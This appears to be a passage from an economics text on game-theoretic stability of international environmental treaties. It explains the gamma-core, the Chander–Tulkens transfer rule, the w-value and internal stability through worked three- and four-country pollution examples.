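An example with three countries that share the same air shows how much the outsiders would lose from such hostility. Each unit of pollution abatement, wherever it takes place, is worth 1 to country 1, 2 to country 2 and 3 to country 3. Abating q units costs a country q²/2, so its next unit costs about q. Without a treaty, each country counts only its own benefit, and they abate 1, 2 and 3 units respectively. The total is 6 units, and the payoffs are 5.5, 10 and 13.5, or 29 together. Under a treaty of all three, they count their combined benefit of 6 per unit, so each abates 6 units. The 18 units bring benefits of 108 at a cost of 54, which leaves 54 to divide, 25 more than without a treaty.

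Suppose country 1 leaves and the other two hurt it as much as they can, by stopping abatement. Country 1 then gets 0.5, instead of the 5.5 it would get if they each acted in their own interest. Inflicting this loss of 5 leaves country 2 worse off by 8 and country 3 by 10.5. If every group expects such treatment, the division (5, 9, 40) is in the core, although countries 1 and 2 would both be better off with no treaty.

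Karl-Göran Mäler's acid rain game of 1989 assumed that outsiders would do their worst to a departing group, and it put no ceiling on how much a country could emit. Outsiders could therefore do unlimited harm, so no group could guarantee itself anything. Every efficient outcome was then in the core, however it divided the gains, and Mäler concluded that the core was useless for such problems. In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, Chander and Tulkens (1997) instead blame the assumption about outsiders. They argue that a departing group has no reason to expect the outsiders to do their worst, since that may hurt the outsiders too.

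The beta assumption differs from the alpha assumption in letting S choose its reply after seeing the outsiders' hostile move. Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that the two assumptions give coalitions the same worths for pollution of this kind, so switching to beta doesn't avoid the problems with alpha.

Assuming that outsiders carry on as before is no better. If country 1 left while the others kept abating 6 units each, it would get 12.5. On the same assumption, country 2 would get 26 and country 3 would get 40.5. These payoffs add up to 79, but the treaty produces only 54. Chander and Tulkens prove that no outcome in their model survives departures of this kind, and they object that outsiders have no reason to keep their actions unchanged once S has changed its own.

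### The gamma worth

The assumption that Chander and Tulkens proposed in papers of 1995 and 1997 lies between these two. When a group S leaves,

1. the members of S choose the actions that maximise their total payoff, given what the outsiders do;
2. each outsider chooses the action that maximises its own payoff, given what everyone else does;
3. the worth of S is what its members earn in total when these choices are all best responses to one another.

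The third step describes a Nash equilibrium in which S counts as one player, so no player gains by changing its choice alone. Chander and Tulkens call it a partial agreement equilibrium with respect to S. The payoff of S in this equilibrium is its gamma worth, and the gamma-core is the set of allocations that pay every group at least its gamma worth. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz had studied similar beliefs about outsiders in 1983.

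For the three countries, a pair that leaves counts the benefits of both members, and the third country goes on counting only its own:

| Group that leaves | Abatement by countries 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Gamma worth | Alpha worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 4, 2, 4 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
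| 2 and 3 | 1, 5, 5 | 11 | 30 | 25 |
| None (all three cooperate) | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 54 | 54 |

Countries 2 and 3, for example, together value a unit of abatement at 5, so each abates 5 units, while country 1 still abates 1. The total of 11 units is worth 55 to the pair, and their costs are 12.5 each, which leaves them 30.

In the alpha column, outsiders abate nothing, and the worths are never higher than the gamma worths. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, proves that alpha worths never exceed gamma worths in any strategic game. S replies as well as it can under both assumptions, but outsiders choose their actions to hurt S only under the alpha assumption. Higher worths make the core conditions stricter, so the gamma-core lies within the alpha-core and is usually much smaller. In this example, the gamma-core excludes (5, 9, 40).

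The gamma assumption is still somewhat pessimistic. If country 1 left and the other two stayed together, country 1 would get 10.5, instead of the 5.5 it would get if they separated. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining members would really separate.

### The pollution model and the Chander–Tulkens rule

In the general model, country i emits p<sub>i</sub> and produces g<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>i</sub>) of an ordinary good. Extra emissions raise output by less and less until they add nothing. Total emissions harm every country. Country i's marginal damage, π<sub>i</sub>, is the harm that one more unit of total emissions does to it, measured in units of the good. Its payoff is its consumption minus its damage.

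Without a treaty, each country emits until one more unit would add as much to its own output as to its own damage:

g<sub>i</sub>′(p<sub>i</sub>) = π<sub>i</sub>.

At an efficient outcome, the extra output has to match everyone's damage:

g<sub>i</sub>′(p<sub>i</sub>) = π<sub>1</sub> + … + π<sub>n</sub> for every country i.

The first condition has exactly one solution, the no-treaty emissions p̄, and the second also has exactly one, p\*. Because countries can compensate each other one for one in the good, the efficient emissions p\* do not depend on who is rich or who compensates whom. The treaty's emissions are therefore fixed, and the countries have only the compensation left to negotiate.

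Chander and Tulkens fix the money with a formula. Country i consumes

$$c_i=g_i(\bar p_i)-\frac{\pi_i^*}{\sum_j\pi_j^*}\Bigl[\sum_j g_j(\bar p_j)-\sum_j g_j(p_j^*)\Bigr],$$

where π<sub>i</sub>\* is its marginal damage at the efficient outcome. The bracket is the output that all countries together give up by moving from no treaty to the efficient emissions, which is the total cost of the treaty. Each country keeps what it would have produced without the treaty and then pays a share of the total cost in proportion to its marginal damage. Whatever abatement it carries out itself, the others reimburse, apart from its own share.

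The three countries' total costs are 7 without a treaty and 54 with one, so the treaty adds 47. Their shares of this increase are one sixth, one third and one half.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from 18 units of abatement | 18 | 36 | 54 | 108 |
| Less the abatement cost it would bear anyway | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Less its share of the 47 | 7.83 | 15.67 | 23.5 | 47 |
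| Payoff | 9.67 | 18.33 | 26 | 54 |

Country 3 makes a net payment of 10, of which country 1 receives 9.67 and country 2 receives 0.33. Every group gets more than its gamma worth:

| Group | Gamma worth | The rule pays | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9.67 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 10 | 18.33 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 26 | 12.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 24 | 35.67 | 11.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 30 | 44.33 | 14.33 |

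Chander and Tulkens also considered a formula with a different baseline, which shares the whole cost of abatement counted from uncontrolled emissions, but they could not prove the same result for it. In this example, that formula pays (9, 18, 27), which is also in the gamma-core.

### Why no group does better by leaving

Chander and Tulkens first tried the two standard ways to show that a core is nonempty, which are to prove that the game is balanced or convex. Neither worked for them, so they proved directly that their allocation belongs to the gamma-core. The argument is easiest when marginal damage is constant, as it is for the three countries.

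Suppose countries 2 and 3 leave and get 30, and all three countries then sign a new treaty from that position. They move to 6 units each and share the additional cost in proportion to marginal damage, as before.

The new treaty raises the pair's payoff from 30 to 41.25. A country's marginal cost reaches 6 only at its last unit, so each additional unit costs less than 6. The pair pays five sixths of that cost, which is less than 5, and each unit is worth 5 to it.

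Country 1 gets 12.75 under the new treaty, compared with 9.67 under the original one. It abates 1 unit before either treaty, so its starting point is the same. But countries 2 and 3 have already paid for part of the abatement themselves before the new treaty, so the cost left to share is 28.5 instead of 47. Country 1 pays a sixth of this smaller sum.

Both treaties divide the same total of 54. Country 1 gets less under the original treaty, so countries 2 and 3 together get more than 41.25, which is more than the 30 they get by leaving. The same reasoning applies to any group and any number of countries, as long as marginal damage is constant.

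When marginal damage rises with pollution, countries' choices affect one another. If S cuts its emissions, the cleaner air leads outsiders to emit more. Chander and Tulkens show that this response never fully offsets the cut, so total emissions do not rise. The proof also requires that no member of S emit more than it would without a treaty, which is harder to guarantee. The second theorem therefore assumes that, for any group of two or more countries, the members' marginal damages at the efficient outcome add up to at least any one member's marginal damage without a treaty. This means marginal damage must not fall too steeply as the air gets cleaner.

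The theorem also holds if all countries have the same damage function, even if their technologies differ. That case matters because Mäler, Scott Barrett, and Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco had used identical countries to argue that full cooperation would fail. The conclusions differ because of different assumptions about what a country that leaves can expect from the others, not because of different economics of pollution.

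### Existence without the extra condition

Helm (2001), in *On the existence of a cooperative solution for a coalitional game*, removed the extra condition by proving that the gamma worths form a balanced game under the standard convexity assumptions. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the gamma-core is therefore nonempty. Flåm (2002), in *Balanced Environmental Games*, gives a similar proof that also covers several pollutants and production harmed by pollution.

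The idea is to turn any part-time schedule of coalitions into a single plan for everybody. For example, if each pair of countries works together half the time, the schedule earns (18 + 24 + 30)/2 = 36. Country 1 abates 3 units when it works with country 2 and 4 units with country 3, for an average of 3.5. Countries 2 and 3 average 4 and 4.5 units. In the single plan, all three countries abate their averages all the time, for a total of 12 units.

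This plan is better than the schedule because steady abatement costs less than uneven abatement when marginal costs rise, and because every country gets cleaner air than it had on average in its own coalitions. Country 1, for instance, saw total abatement of 9 and 10 units in its two pairs. The plan gives it 12, because country 3 is no longer an outsider abating only 3 units. The plan earns 47.75 in total, and the grand coalition can do at least as well, so v(N) is at least 36. The argument works for every schedule. A single member may emit more than it would alone, but a coalition as a whole never emits more than its members would without a treaty, and outsiders never emit less than they would without one. Averaged over the schedule, outsiders therefore pollute at least as much in total as cooperating members do.

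Flåm makes that last fact the central assumption. The core can be nonempty as long as a departing group can foresee the outsiders' total emissions and outsiders pollute more on average than cooperating parties do. Outsiders need not play exactly the Nash equilibrium on which Chander and Tulkens rely.

Balancedness shows that a core allocation exists but does not identify one. The older result is more useful to a negotiator in that respect because it includes a formula.

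### Other games

Helm's averaging argument uses very little that is specific to pollution. It relies on each country's payoff depending on its own action and the sum of everyone's actions. Stamatopoulos (2018), in *On the γ-core of asymmetric aggregative games*, extends it to other games with this structure, including public goods, contests, cost sharing and oligopoly (a market with a few firms). The players may differ, but each player's payoff must always fall, or always rise, with the sum of actions, and the return to a player's own action must shrink as that action or the sum grows.

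The averaging step also needs payoffs that are jointly concave in the player's own action and the sum. The pollution model has this property, but the simplest oligopoly, in which a firm earns (12 − Q)q when it produces q and the market total is Q, does not. Chander shows separately that the gamma-core is nonempty for oligopoly, and infers that an industry will merge into a monopoly unless the law prevents it. A stable grand coalition can therefore harm people outside the game, in this case buyers.

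*The Core of Aggregative Cooperative Games with Externalities* (Stamatopoulos, 2015) considers games in which each player loses when the sum of actions rises. If the players are identical, the equal split is in the gamma-core. When a group leaves, its members limit their actions to avoid harming one another, but the outsiders do not. Each outsider therefore earns at least as much as each member, so the members' average is no higher than the average over all players. An equal split in the grand coalition gives every player at least that overall average, and usually more.

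The same paper shows that, with n identical players, a group of s has no reason to leave if it expects the outsiders to form at least n − s − (s − 1) coalitions. Out of ten players, a group of three would stay if it expected the other seven to split into five or more coalitions. In games with linear payoffs, three coalitions would be enough. For a single leaver, both conditions require nine coalitions, so all the others must act alone. Weakening the assumption that outsiders all act alone therefore helps only against departures by groups. *On the core of economies with multilateral environmental externalities* (Stamatopoulos, 2021) returns to pollution, lets a departing group attach probabilities to the ways outsiders could group themselves, and gives conditions under which the core is still nonempty.

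### Who gets the surplus

Under the Chander–Tulkens rule, the three countries gain 4.17, 8.33 and 12.5 compared with no treaty, in the same 1 : 2 : 3 ratio as their marginal damages. Country 1 gains the least, although it increases its abatement the most, from 1 unit to 6.

*Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) explains this by separating two roles that a country usually combines, polluter and victim. Suppose an upstream country pollutes a river and only a downstream country suffers from it. Abating q units again costs q²/2, and each unit is worth 6 to the downstream country. Without an agreement, the upstream country abates nothing. With one, it abates 6 units at a cost of 18, and the downstream country gains 36. The rule makes the downstream country pay exactly 18, so the polluter is no better or worse off than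 without the agreement and the victim keeps the whole surplus of 18. With several victims, the rule still gives them the surplus, as if they had bargained as one.

This can be seen as generous to victims, who get the surplus, or to polluters, who never have to pay for cleaning up. The polluter is no better off inside the agreement than outside it, like the owners of right gloves who receive nothing in the core. It therefore has no reason to stay if signing itself would make it even slightly worse off, though otherwise it has no reason to leave.

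The gamma-core doesn't require this division. In the river example it contains every split of the surplus, including the one that gives all 18 to the polluter. Among the three countries, (5.5, 12.5, 36) and (24, 16.5, 13.5) are both in the gamma-core. The first gives country 1 only what it would have without any treaty, and the second gives country 3 only what it would have. Country 1's payment can be anything from 5.5 to 24, country 2's anything from 10 to 30 and country 3's anything from 13.5 to 36, as long as each pair also receives at least its worth and the total is 54. So the gamma-core guarantees each country and each group a minimum, and leaves a wide range above it to bargaining or to some other principle of division, such as the Shapley value of the same worths.

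Chander and Tulkens assumed in 1997 that everyone knows every country's damages, but they conceded in a later paper that a country can profit by understating its own. Suppose country 3 claims to gain only 2 per unit. The treaty then requires 5 units from each country instead of 6, and country 3's share of the treaty's cost falls from one half to two fifths. Its true payoff rises from 26 to 29.8, while the other two countries lose a total of 5.3.

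### Reaching the gamma-core through a market

The Chander–Tulkens rule sets the payments between countries. *The w-value* (Fan and Wang, 2025) uses prices instead. Each country starts with permits equal to its no-treaty emissions and receives a price for every unit it cuts below that level. The price equals the sum of all countries' marginal damages at the efficient outcome. Each country also pays its own marginal damage for every unit by which total emissions fall. Total receipts equal total payments because these charges add up to the price. The price induces every country to choose its efficient emissions. Each country's resulting payoff is its w-value.

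Among the three countries, the price is 6 and total abatement rises by 12 units. Country 1 contributes 5 of them, receives 30 and pays 12 for the cleaner air. Its payoff under the treaty without transfers is 0, so the net payment of 18 brings it to 18. The other two also happen to end up with 18. The gains over no treaty are 12.5, 8 and 4.5, almost the reverse of those under the Chander–Tulkens rule. With constant marginal damage, each country's charge equals its whole benefit from the additional abatement, so the surplus goes to those who abate. In the river example, the polluter would get all of it.

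Fan and Wang prove that the w-value is in the gamma-core. They assume that marginal damage rises with pollution, but a short argument also covers constant marginal damage. At these prices, no group could improve on its payoff even if it could choose its own emissions and the level of total pollution separately. If it chose the levels that would result if it left, it would get its gamma worth, plus the price for its own cut in emissions, minus its charge for the fall in total pollution. The total falls by no more than the group's own cut, because outsiders respond to cleaner air by emitting the same or more. The price per unit is also at least as high as the group's charge per unit, so the payment for its cut at least covers the charge. The w-value therefore gives the group at least its gamma worth.

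This argument does without the extra condition in Chander and Tulkens's second theorem, and Fan and Wang's own four-agent example shows why that is useful. One agent's damage grows with the cube of total pollution. When it teams up with the largest polluter, the air improves so much that it nearly doubles its emissions, from 0.123 to 0.227, compared with no cooperation. The condition rules out exactly this. The total payoff in the example is 24.3 without a treaty and 33.5 with one, and both rules turn out to divide the 33.5 within the gamma-core:

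| Agent | No treaty | w-value | Chander–Tulkens rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest polluter) | 14.62 | 17.58 | 15.80 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 4.28 | 4.92 |
| 3 (highest marginal damage under the treaty) | 0.33 | 2.94 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 6.78 | 8.74 | 8.96 |

The rules differ less when marginal damage is rising, because victims now keep part of the surplus under the w-value too. Agent 1, which makes most of the cuts, still does much better under the w-value.

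Fan and Wang also argue that the w-value is the only possible outcome, because under any other division some agent gets less than its w-value and will withdraw. This is not convincing. Country 1 could object that the Chander–Tulkens rule gives it 9.67, well below its w-value of 18, but it has no reason to leave, because under the gamma assumption it would then get only 5.5.

Using a market does not favour one division over another either. Chander and Tulkens point out that ordinary tradable permits can also produce their allocation if the initial allowances are right. For the three countries, the permit price would be 6 and trade would lead each of them to abate 6 units. The treaty would set their abatement obligations before trade at 4.39, 5.94 and 7.67 units to reach the Chander–Tulkens payoffs, or at 3, 6 and 9 units to reach the w-values.

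## The dispute over how the remaining members respond to a departure

If country 1 leaves the three-country treaty, countries 2 and 3 get a total of 30 if they stay together and 23.5 if they separate. Under the gamma assumption, they separate anyway. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) assumed instead that the remaining members keep cooperating, and concluded that large treaties rarely hold. Tulkens (2014) notes in *Internal vs. Core Coalitional Stability in the Environmental Externality Game* that economists have since written far more about the stability test based on this assumption than about the core.

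### Internal and external stability

A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving alone while the others stay together. It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised this test in 1983 for price cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without restricting its own output. For a treaty that includes every country, only internal stability matters, because no country is left to join.

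A country that leaves the treaty benefits in the same way from the abatement that the others continue:

| Country that leaves | Abatement by countries 1, 2 and 3 | It gets, if the others stay together | It gets, if they separate | Chander–Tulkens payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5, 5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | **9.67** |
| 2 | 4, 2, 4 | 18 | 10 | 18.33 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 22.5 | 13.5 | 26 |
| Total | | 51 | 29 | 54 |

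The abatement figures apply when the remaining countries stay together after one leaves. The Chander–Tulkens rule keeps countries 2 and 3 in the coalition but not country 1, which would gain 0.83 by leaving. The w-value pays 18 to each country and instead fails to keep country 3, which could get 22.5.

### When any payment rule can pass

Write ℓ<sub>i</sub> for what member i would get by leaving alone while the others stay together. Internal stability requires x<sub>i</sub> ≥ ℓ<sub>i</sub> for every member. Adding these requirements gives

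$$\sum_{i\in N}\ell_i\le v(N).$$

Some payment rule can make the grand coalition internally stable exactly when this inequality holds, because only then is there enough money to pay every member ℓ<sub>i</sub>. For the three countries, 51 is less than 54, so the treaty can hold if it pays country 1 a little more.

The left-hand side adds up payoffs that could never occur together, because each member's claim assumes that all the others keep abating. The claims can therefore easily exceed what there is to share. Take four identical countries, each of which gains 1 from every unit of abatement by any country and spends q²/2 to abate q units itself. Under full cooperation, each abates 4 units and gets 16 − 8 = 8. If one leaves, the other three abate 3 units each and the leaver abates 1, so the leaver gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The four claims add up to 38, but the treaty produces only 32. Under the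 gamma assumption, a leaver would get 3.5, and an equal split is well inside the core.

With n identical countries of this kind, each gets n²/2 under full cooperation and (n − 1)² + ½ by leaving, so the condition holds only for n up to 3. The same calculation applies to a smaller coalition surrounded by outsiders, so at most three countries can form an internally stable coalition, however many countries there are. If three out of ten cooperate, the world achieves 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

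A coalition can be easier to hold together when the countries are unequal. Suppose three countries gain 1 per unit of abatement and a fourth gains 5. Full cooperation is then worth 128. Each small country could get 21.5 by leaving, and the large one 57.5. These amounts total 122, which is less than 128, so a suitable rule can keep all four in. The large country would get only 57.5 because the others would abate 3 units each without it, instead of 8. Weikard (2009), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, likewise finds that large coalitions may well be stable in a public goods game when the players differ and the payments suit them.

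Barrett suggested that cooperation is more likely to be stable when there is little to gain from it, but this example does not fit that pattern. The treaty with the large country raises the total payoff from 50 to 128, a bigger proportional gain than the rise from 14 to 32 for the four identical countries, whose treaty fails.

### Paying members what they could get by leaving

The obvious way to pass the test is to start from the claims. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, pay each member of a coalition S

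$$x_i=\ell_i+\lambda_i\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{j\in S}\ell_j\Bigr],$$

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is now what member i would get by leaving S, v(S) is what S earns while everyone outside it acts alone, and the weights λ<sub>i</sub> are not negative and add up to 1. In the three-country treaty, the remainder is 3. Split equally, it brings the payments to 11.5, 19 and 23.5. Country 3 receives 2.5 less than under the Chander–Tulkens rule, and most of that goes to country 1.

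The weights determine how the remainder is divided but do not affect which coalitions are stable. A coalition is internally stable under any weights if it can cover its members' claims, and no rule can stabilise it otherwise. Weikard calls rules of this kind optimal because they stabilise every coalition that any rule could stabilise.

Eyckmans and Finus illustrate the scheme with four players, a, b, c and d. Together they earn 17⅔. If each could leave while the others stayed, they would get 4⅓, 7, 3 and 4⅓ respectively. These add up to 18⅔, so the grand coalition earns 1 too little to give every player enough to stay. Without d, the other three earn 9 and could get only 3⅓, 2⅓ and 1 by leaving, a total of 6⅔, so the scheme holds them together. Including d's payoff as an outsider, the four players then earn 13⅓, about three quarters of what they would earn under full cooperation.

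The Shapley value of the game among a, b and c would split the 9 into payments of 2⅓, 3⅓ and 3⅓, respectively. Player a would leave because it could get 3⅓ outside the coalition, even though c receives more than three times what it could claim. No coalition in this example is both internally and externally stable under the Shapley value, because a player who adds little, and so is paid little, may still gain a lot by staying out while the others cooperate.

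Eyckmans and Finus prove a further property of the scheme when outsiders benefit from cooperation. Of all the coalitions that can cover their members' claims, the one with the highest total payoff for everyone, outsiders included, is also externally stable. An outsider would want to join only if the enlarged coalition could cover all its members' claims with something to spare. The members would then be better off than before and the remaining outsiders no worse off, so the total payoff would be higher, contradicting the assumption that the original coalition had the highest total.

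The theorem does not show that this best coalition will form. In the four-player example, five coalitions are stable under the scheme, with totals from 5⅓ to 13⅓. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, report that the rule can stop being optimal once members can reopen the treaty, so the scheme may need changes.

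All these difficulties come from positive externalities, where cooperation benefits outsiders. If cooperation hurts outsiders, as a customs union with a common external tariff may do, a member that leaves is exposed to that harm. Eyckmans and Finus show that in this case the grand coalition is the only stable one under their scheme, as long as a coalition and a newcomer never earn less together than apart.

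### A guarantee for individuals and a guarantee for groups

Internal stability sets a higher minimum payment for each member than the gamma-core does, but it sets no minimum for groups. To illustrate, suppose the river example has two upstream polluters, with the same costs and benefits as before. The three countries together earn 36. A country that left alone would get nothing, because an upstream country would lose its compensation and the downstream country would get no abatement. Every division without negative payments is therefore internally stable.

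Suppose the downstream country gets 6, one upstream country gets 24 and the other gets 6. The two countries that get 6 could leave together and earn 18 instead of 12. Only one country would remain, so nobody has to guess whether the remaining members would stay together. The core conditions rule out this division because they limit each upstream country to 18. A sponsor who checks only whether single members would leave could miss this threat.

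Tulkens tries to reconcile the two tests by looking for allocations that meet both, which he calls "fully cooperative". These cover each single member's claim ℓ<sub>i</sub> and each larger group's gamma worth. The equal-weights payments of 11.5, 19 and 23.5 to the three countries qualify. Tulkens asserts that such allocations exist whenever the individual claims add up to no more than v(N).

His proof does not establish this, because it never uses the limit on the claims. It adapts Helm's averaging argument and relies on the curvature of the production and damage functions. The four identical countries have functions of the same kind, but no such allocation exists for them, so a valid proof would have to use the limit.

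For three countries the claim is nevertheless correct, and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives a short proof. There are three kinds of schedule to check:

- If each country works alone, the condition is that the three claims fit within v(N), which Tulkens assumes.
- If one country works alone and the other two as a pair, the single country's claim and the pair's worth come from the same outcome, so together they cannot exceed v(N).
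- If every pair runs half the time, only gamma worths are involved, and Helm's theorem applies.

With four or more countries there are further combinations of individual claims and group worths, and these still need a proof.

### Would the others really separate?

Barrett's charge against the gamma-core is that the threat to separate is not credible, because the members who carried it out would hurt themselves. The three-country figures bear him out:

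| Country that leaves | The other two get together | They get separately | Separating costs them | It costs the leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 23.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 15.5 | 2.5 | 9 |

If the decision is made once and for all, the remaining pair should stay together whoever leaves. Chander and Tulkens reply that tolerating a departure makes sense only if the leaver is unimportant. If the leaver would have abated a lot or paid a large share of the costs, they argue, the others do better to threaten to break up. The table partly supports them. When country 3 leaves, breaking up harms the others little and country 3 a lot. The reverse is true when country 1 leaves. But even against country 3, the others would lose something by carrying out the threat, so it needs a further justification.

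In *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, Chander (2003) analyzes the response to a departure by letting members look beyond the immediate result. His example has three identical countries, with gains measured against having no treaty. Under full cooperation, each gains 1/3. If one stays out and the other two cooperate, it gains 3/8 and they gain 1/8 each.

In each round of negotiations, every country announces whether it will join, and then all of them choose their emissions. If all three join, full cooperation takes effect. If any country refuses, the other two do not cooperate with each other either, and everyone tries again in the next round.

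Suppose country 3 refuses. The other two could cooperate as a pair and take 1/8 each. If each acts alone instead, they gain nothing now but expect 1/3 each from the next round. Waiting is better if they value a payoff one round later at more than 3/8 of the same payoff today, which requires very little patience. Refusing would then only delay country 3's own share, so it joins at once.

The argument is weak because it relies on the expectation that country 3 will join next time. If the other two countries expect it to refuse in every round, acting alone gains them nothing, however patient they are. They then cooperate as a pair and country 3 is right to stay out, so this pattern of behaviour is also an equilibrium.

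Chander accepts that the game has several equilibria. He sets aside those in which one country stays out, because the countries would have to coordinate on which one, and argues that full cooperation is the natural outcome to expect. This argument is reasonable for identical countries that choose at the same time, but much less convincing after a particular country has publicly left, because then everyone knows which one is staying out.

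Foresight alone does not support the gamma assumption either. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra assumed in 1997 that countries look ahead but that coalitions can only split and never merge. In Chander's example, the pair then stays together because separating would be final. Eric Maskin reached a similar conclusion in 2003 by modelling coalition formation as a sequence of negotiations in which a player can at some point break off communication with others. The others cannot then bring that player back, and the grand coalition does not form.

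Chander and Tulkens object that Maskin's assumption already contains his conclusion. They report that he agrees the grand coalition would form in his public-goods game without that assumption. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Chander, in whose model countries return to full cooperation because everyone expects them to. The underlying disagreement is about whether a country can make its departure final.

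Members can try to settle this in advance by writing the threat into the treaty. Chander points to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which takes effect only if all current and potential nuclear powers join. Such a clause keeps the others from bringing the treaty into force without a holdout, but it does not guarantee that the holdout will join. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. Chander also asked whether the other countries would abandon the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States refused to take part. They went ahead without the United States in 2005, as one would predict from Barrett's argument.

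### Does the rival scheme reward free riding?

Chander and Tulkens also complain that internal stability legitimises free riding and that Eyckmans and Finus's scheme even rewards it. Tulkens describes the payments as carrots for members who are thinking of leaving. Weikard, whom he quotes, instead treats the outside payoff as something a member has a right to.

Whether the payment is a reward or a sensible purchase depends on the same disputed prediction. If countries 2 and 3 would go on cooperating without country 1, it can get 10.5 by leaving, whether they approve or not. Paying it 10.5 to stay leaves them 43.5, compared with 30 if it goes, so refusing would lose them 13.5. If they would separate, country 1 could get only 5.5 by leaving, so paying it 10.5 would give it 5 more than it could get on its own.

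A more practical objection is that the scheme requires the others to know what each member would gain from leaving. Chander and Tulkens ask why a country would report this truthfully while bargaining over its own departure. The question is a good one, but their own rule has a similar weakness, because its charges depend on damages that a country can profit from understating.

Internal stability has its own problem, which appears with five identical countries. Each gets 12.5 under full cooperation. If one leaves and the other four stay together, the leaver gets 16.5, so the treaty fails the test. But the coalition of four fails too, because each member gets 9 and would get 10.5 by leaving. Once a second country has left, the remaining three have no reason to break up. The first leaver therefore ends up with 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gave up.

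With four countries, the leaver is right to expect the others to stay, because the remaining three do hold together. So if countries leave one at a time and foresee who will follow, a treaty among five can hold even though a treaty among four cannot. Assuming that everyone else stays is no safer than assuming that everyone else separates. Huang and Sjöström, and later Kóczy, developed the recursive core to address this problem. They work out what the remaining members would do among themselves before assigning a worth to the group that leaves.

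### Between staying together and separating

A country thinking of leaving may be unsure whether the others would stay together. Let p be the probability that they would, and suppose that otherwise they all separate. Under the Chander–Tulkens rule, country 1 receives 9.67 if it stays and expects 5.5 + 5p if it leaves, so it stays unless p is above 83%. Each of the four identical countries receives 8 if it stays and expects 3.5 + 6p if it leaves, so it stays unless p is above 75%. A treaty that fails the internal stability test can therefore hold even when the others are fairly likely to stay together after a departure.

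The margin narrows as the number of countries grows. With n identical countries of this kind and an equal split, a country stays as long as

$$p\le\frac{n-1}{2(n-2)},$$

which is 56% for ten countries and falls towards one half.

The others could also split partway. If one of the four countries left and the other three broke into a pair and a single country, the leaver would get 5.5, still less than 8. Stamatopoulos's general conditions from 2015 require complete separation to deter a single leaver, but they are sufficient, not necessary, and a partial break-up is enough here.

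Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let a departing group assign any probabilities to the ways the outsiders could arrange themselves, and these beliefs need not match what the outsiders would really do. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat the beliefs as a rule of thumb for games with so many possible arrangements that nobody could work out which one to expect.

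Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's theorem covers games in which coalitions of equal size are interchangeable. For positive externalities, its conditions start with three players and extend to larger games. A player who leaves a group of three must think it sufficiently unlikely that the other two will stay together. Then, each time the number of players rises from n to n + 1, the expected worth of a departing group must fall to at most n/(n + 1) of its previous value. Under these conditions, an equal split is in the core. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos justify the restriction by arguing that outsiders will find it harder to coordinate as their number grows, so the departing group should give less weight to large outside coalitions.

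This condition is demanding, and the pollution example violates it whatever a leaver believes. With three identical countries, a leaver could get at most 4.5, so with four it would have to expect no more than three quarters of that, or about 3.4. But it gets 3.5 even if all the others separate, because the fourth country does some abatement of its own. The equal split among four countries is still in the core for every p up to 75%.

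### Two assumptions called delta

"Delta" has two meanings in this literature, so readers need to check which one an author intends. In the usage that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trace to Hart and Kurz, the delta assumption is that all the outsiders form a single coalition. When only one member leaves, this is the assumption behind internal stability, so country 1's retained payoff is 10.5.

Reddy and Zaccour (2014), in *A friendly computable characteristic function*, use the same letter, delta, for an assumption that Petrosjan and Zaccour introduced in 2003. Under this assumption, the outsiders act as they would have without a treaty, and only the departing group adjusts. Country 1's retained payoff is then 5.5. When marginal damage is constant, outsiders who act alone choose the same abatement whatever the group does, so this delta assumption gives every group its gamma worth.

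The two differ when marginal damage rises with pollution. Outsiders whose emissions are frozen do not offset a group's cuts by emitting more, so the group keeps the full benefit of its cuts and its worth is at least as high as under the gamma assumption. Reddy and Zaccour prove that the core with frozen emissions is nonempty and lies inside the gamma-core.

They name the assumption as the main drawback and do not defend it as realistic. Its advantage is that it requires less computation. A climate model with 16 regions has 65,535 possible coalitions, and under the gamma assumption, all but one of them require solving for an equilibrium between the coalition and the outsiders. If the outsiders' actions are held fixed, one equilibrium is enough, and the remaining calculations are ordinary maximisation problems.

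Changing the definition of the delta-core can reverse a result. For the four identical countries, the delta-core is empty if the outsiders unite, but it contains the equal split if they keep to their no-treaty abatement.

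## The Shapley value when a coalition's worth depends on outsiders

If each country expected the other two to stay together after it left the three-country treaty, country 1 would leave under the Chander–Tulkens rule and country 3 would leave under the w-value. The Shapley value is an obvious alternative, but its formula needs a single worth for each coalition, and with externalities a coalition can have several.

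A partition function gives the worth of each coalition for every way of grouping the players outside it. Country 1 on its own has worth v(1; 2, 3) = 5.5 when countries 2 and 3 stay separate and v(1; 23) = 10.5 when they join together, where the outsiders' groups follow the semicolon.

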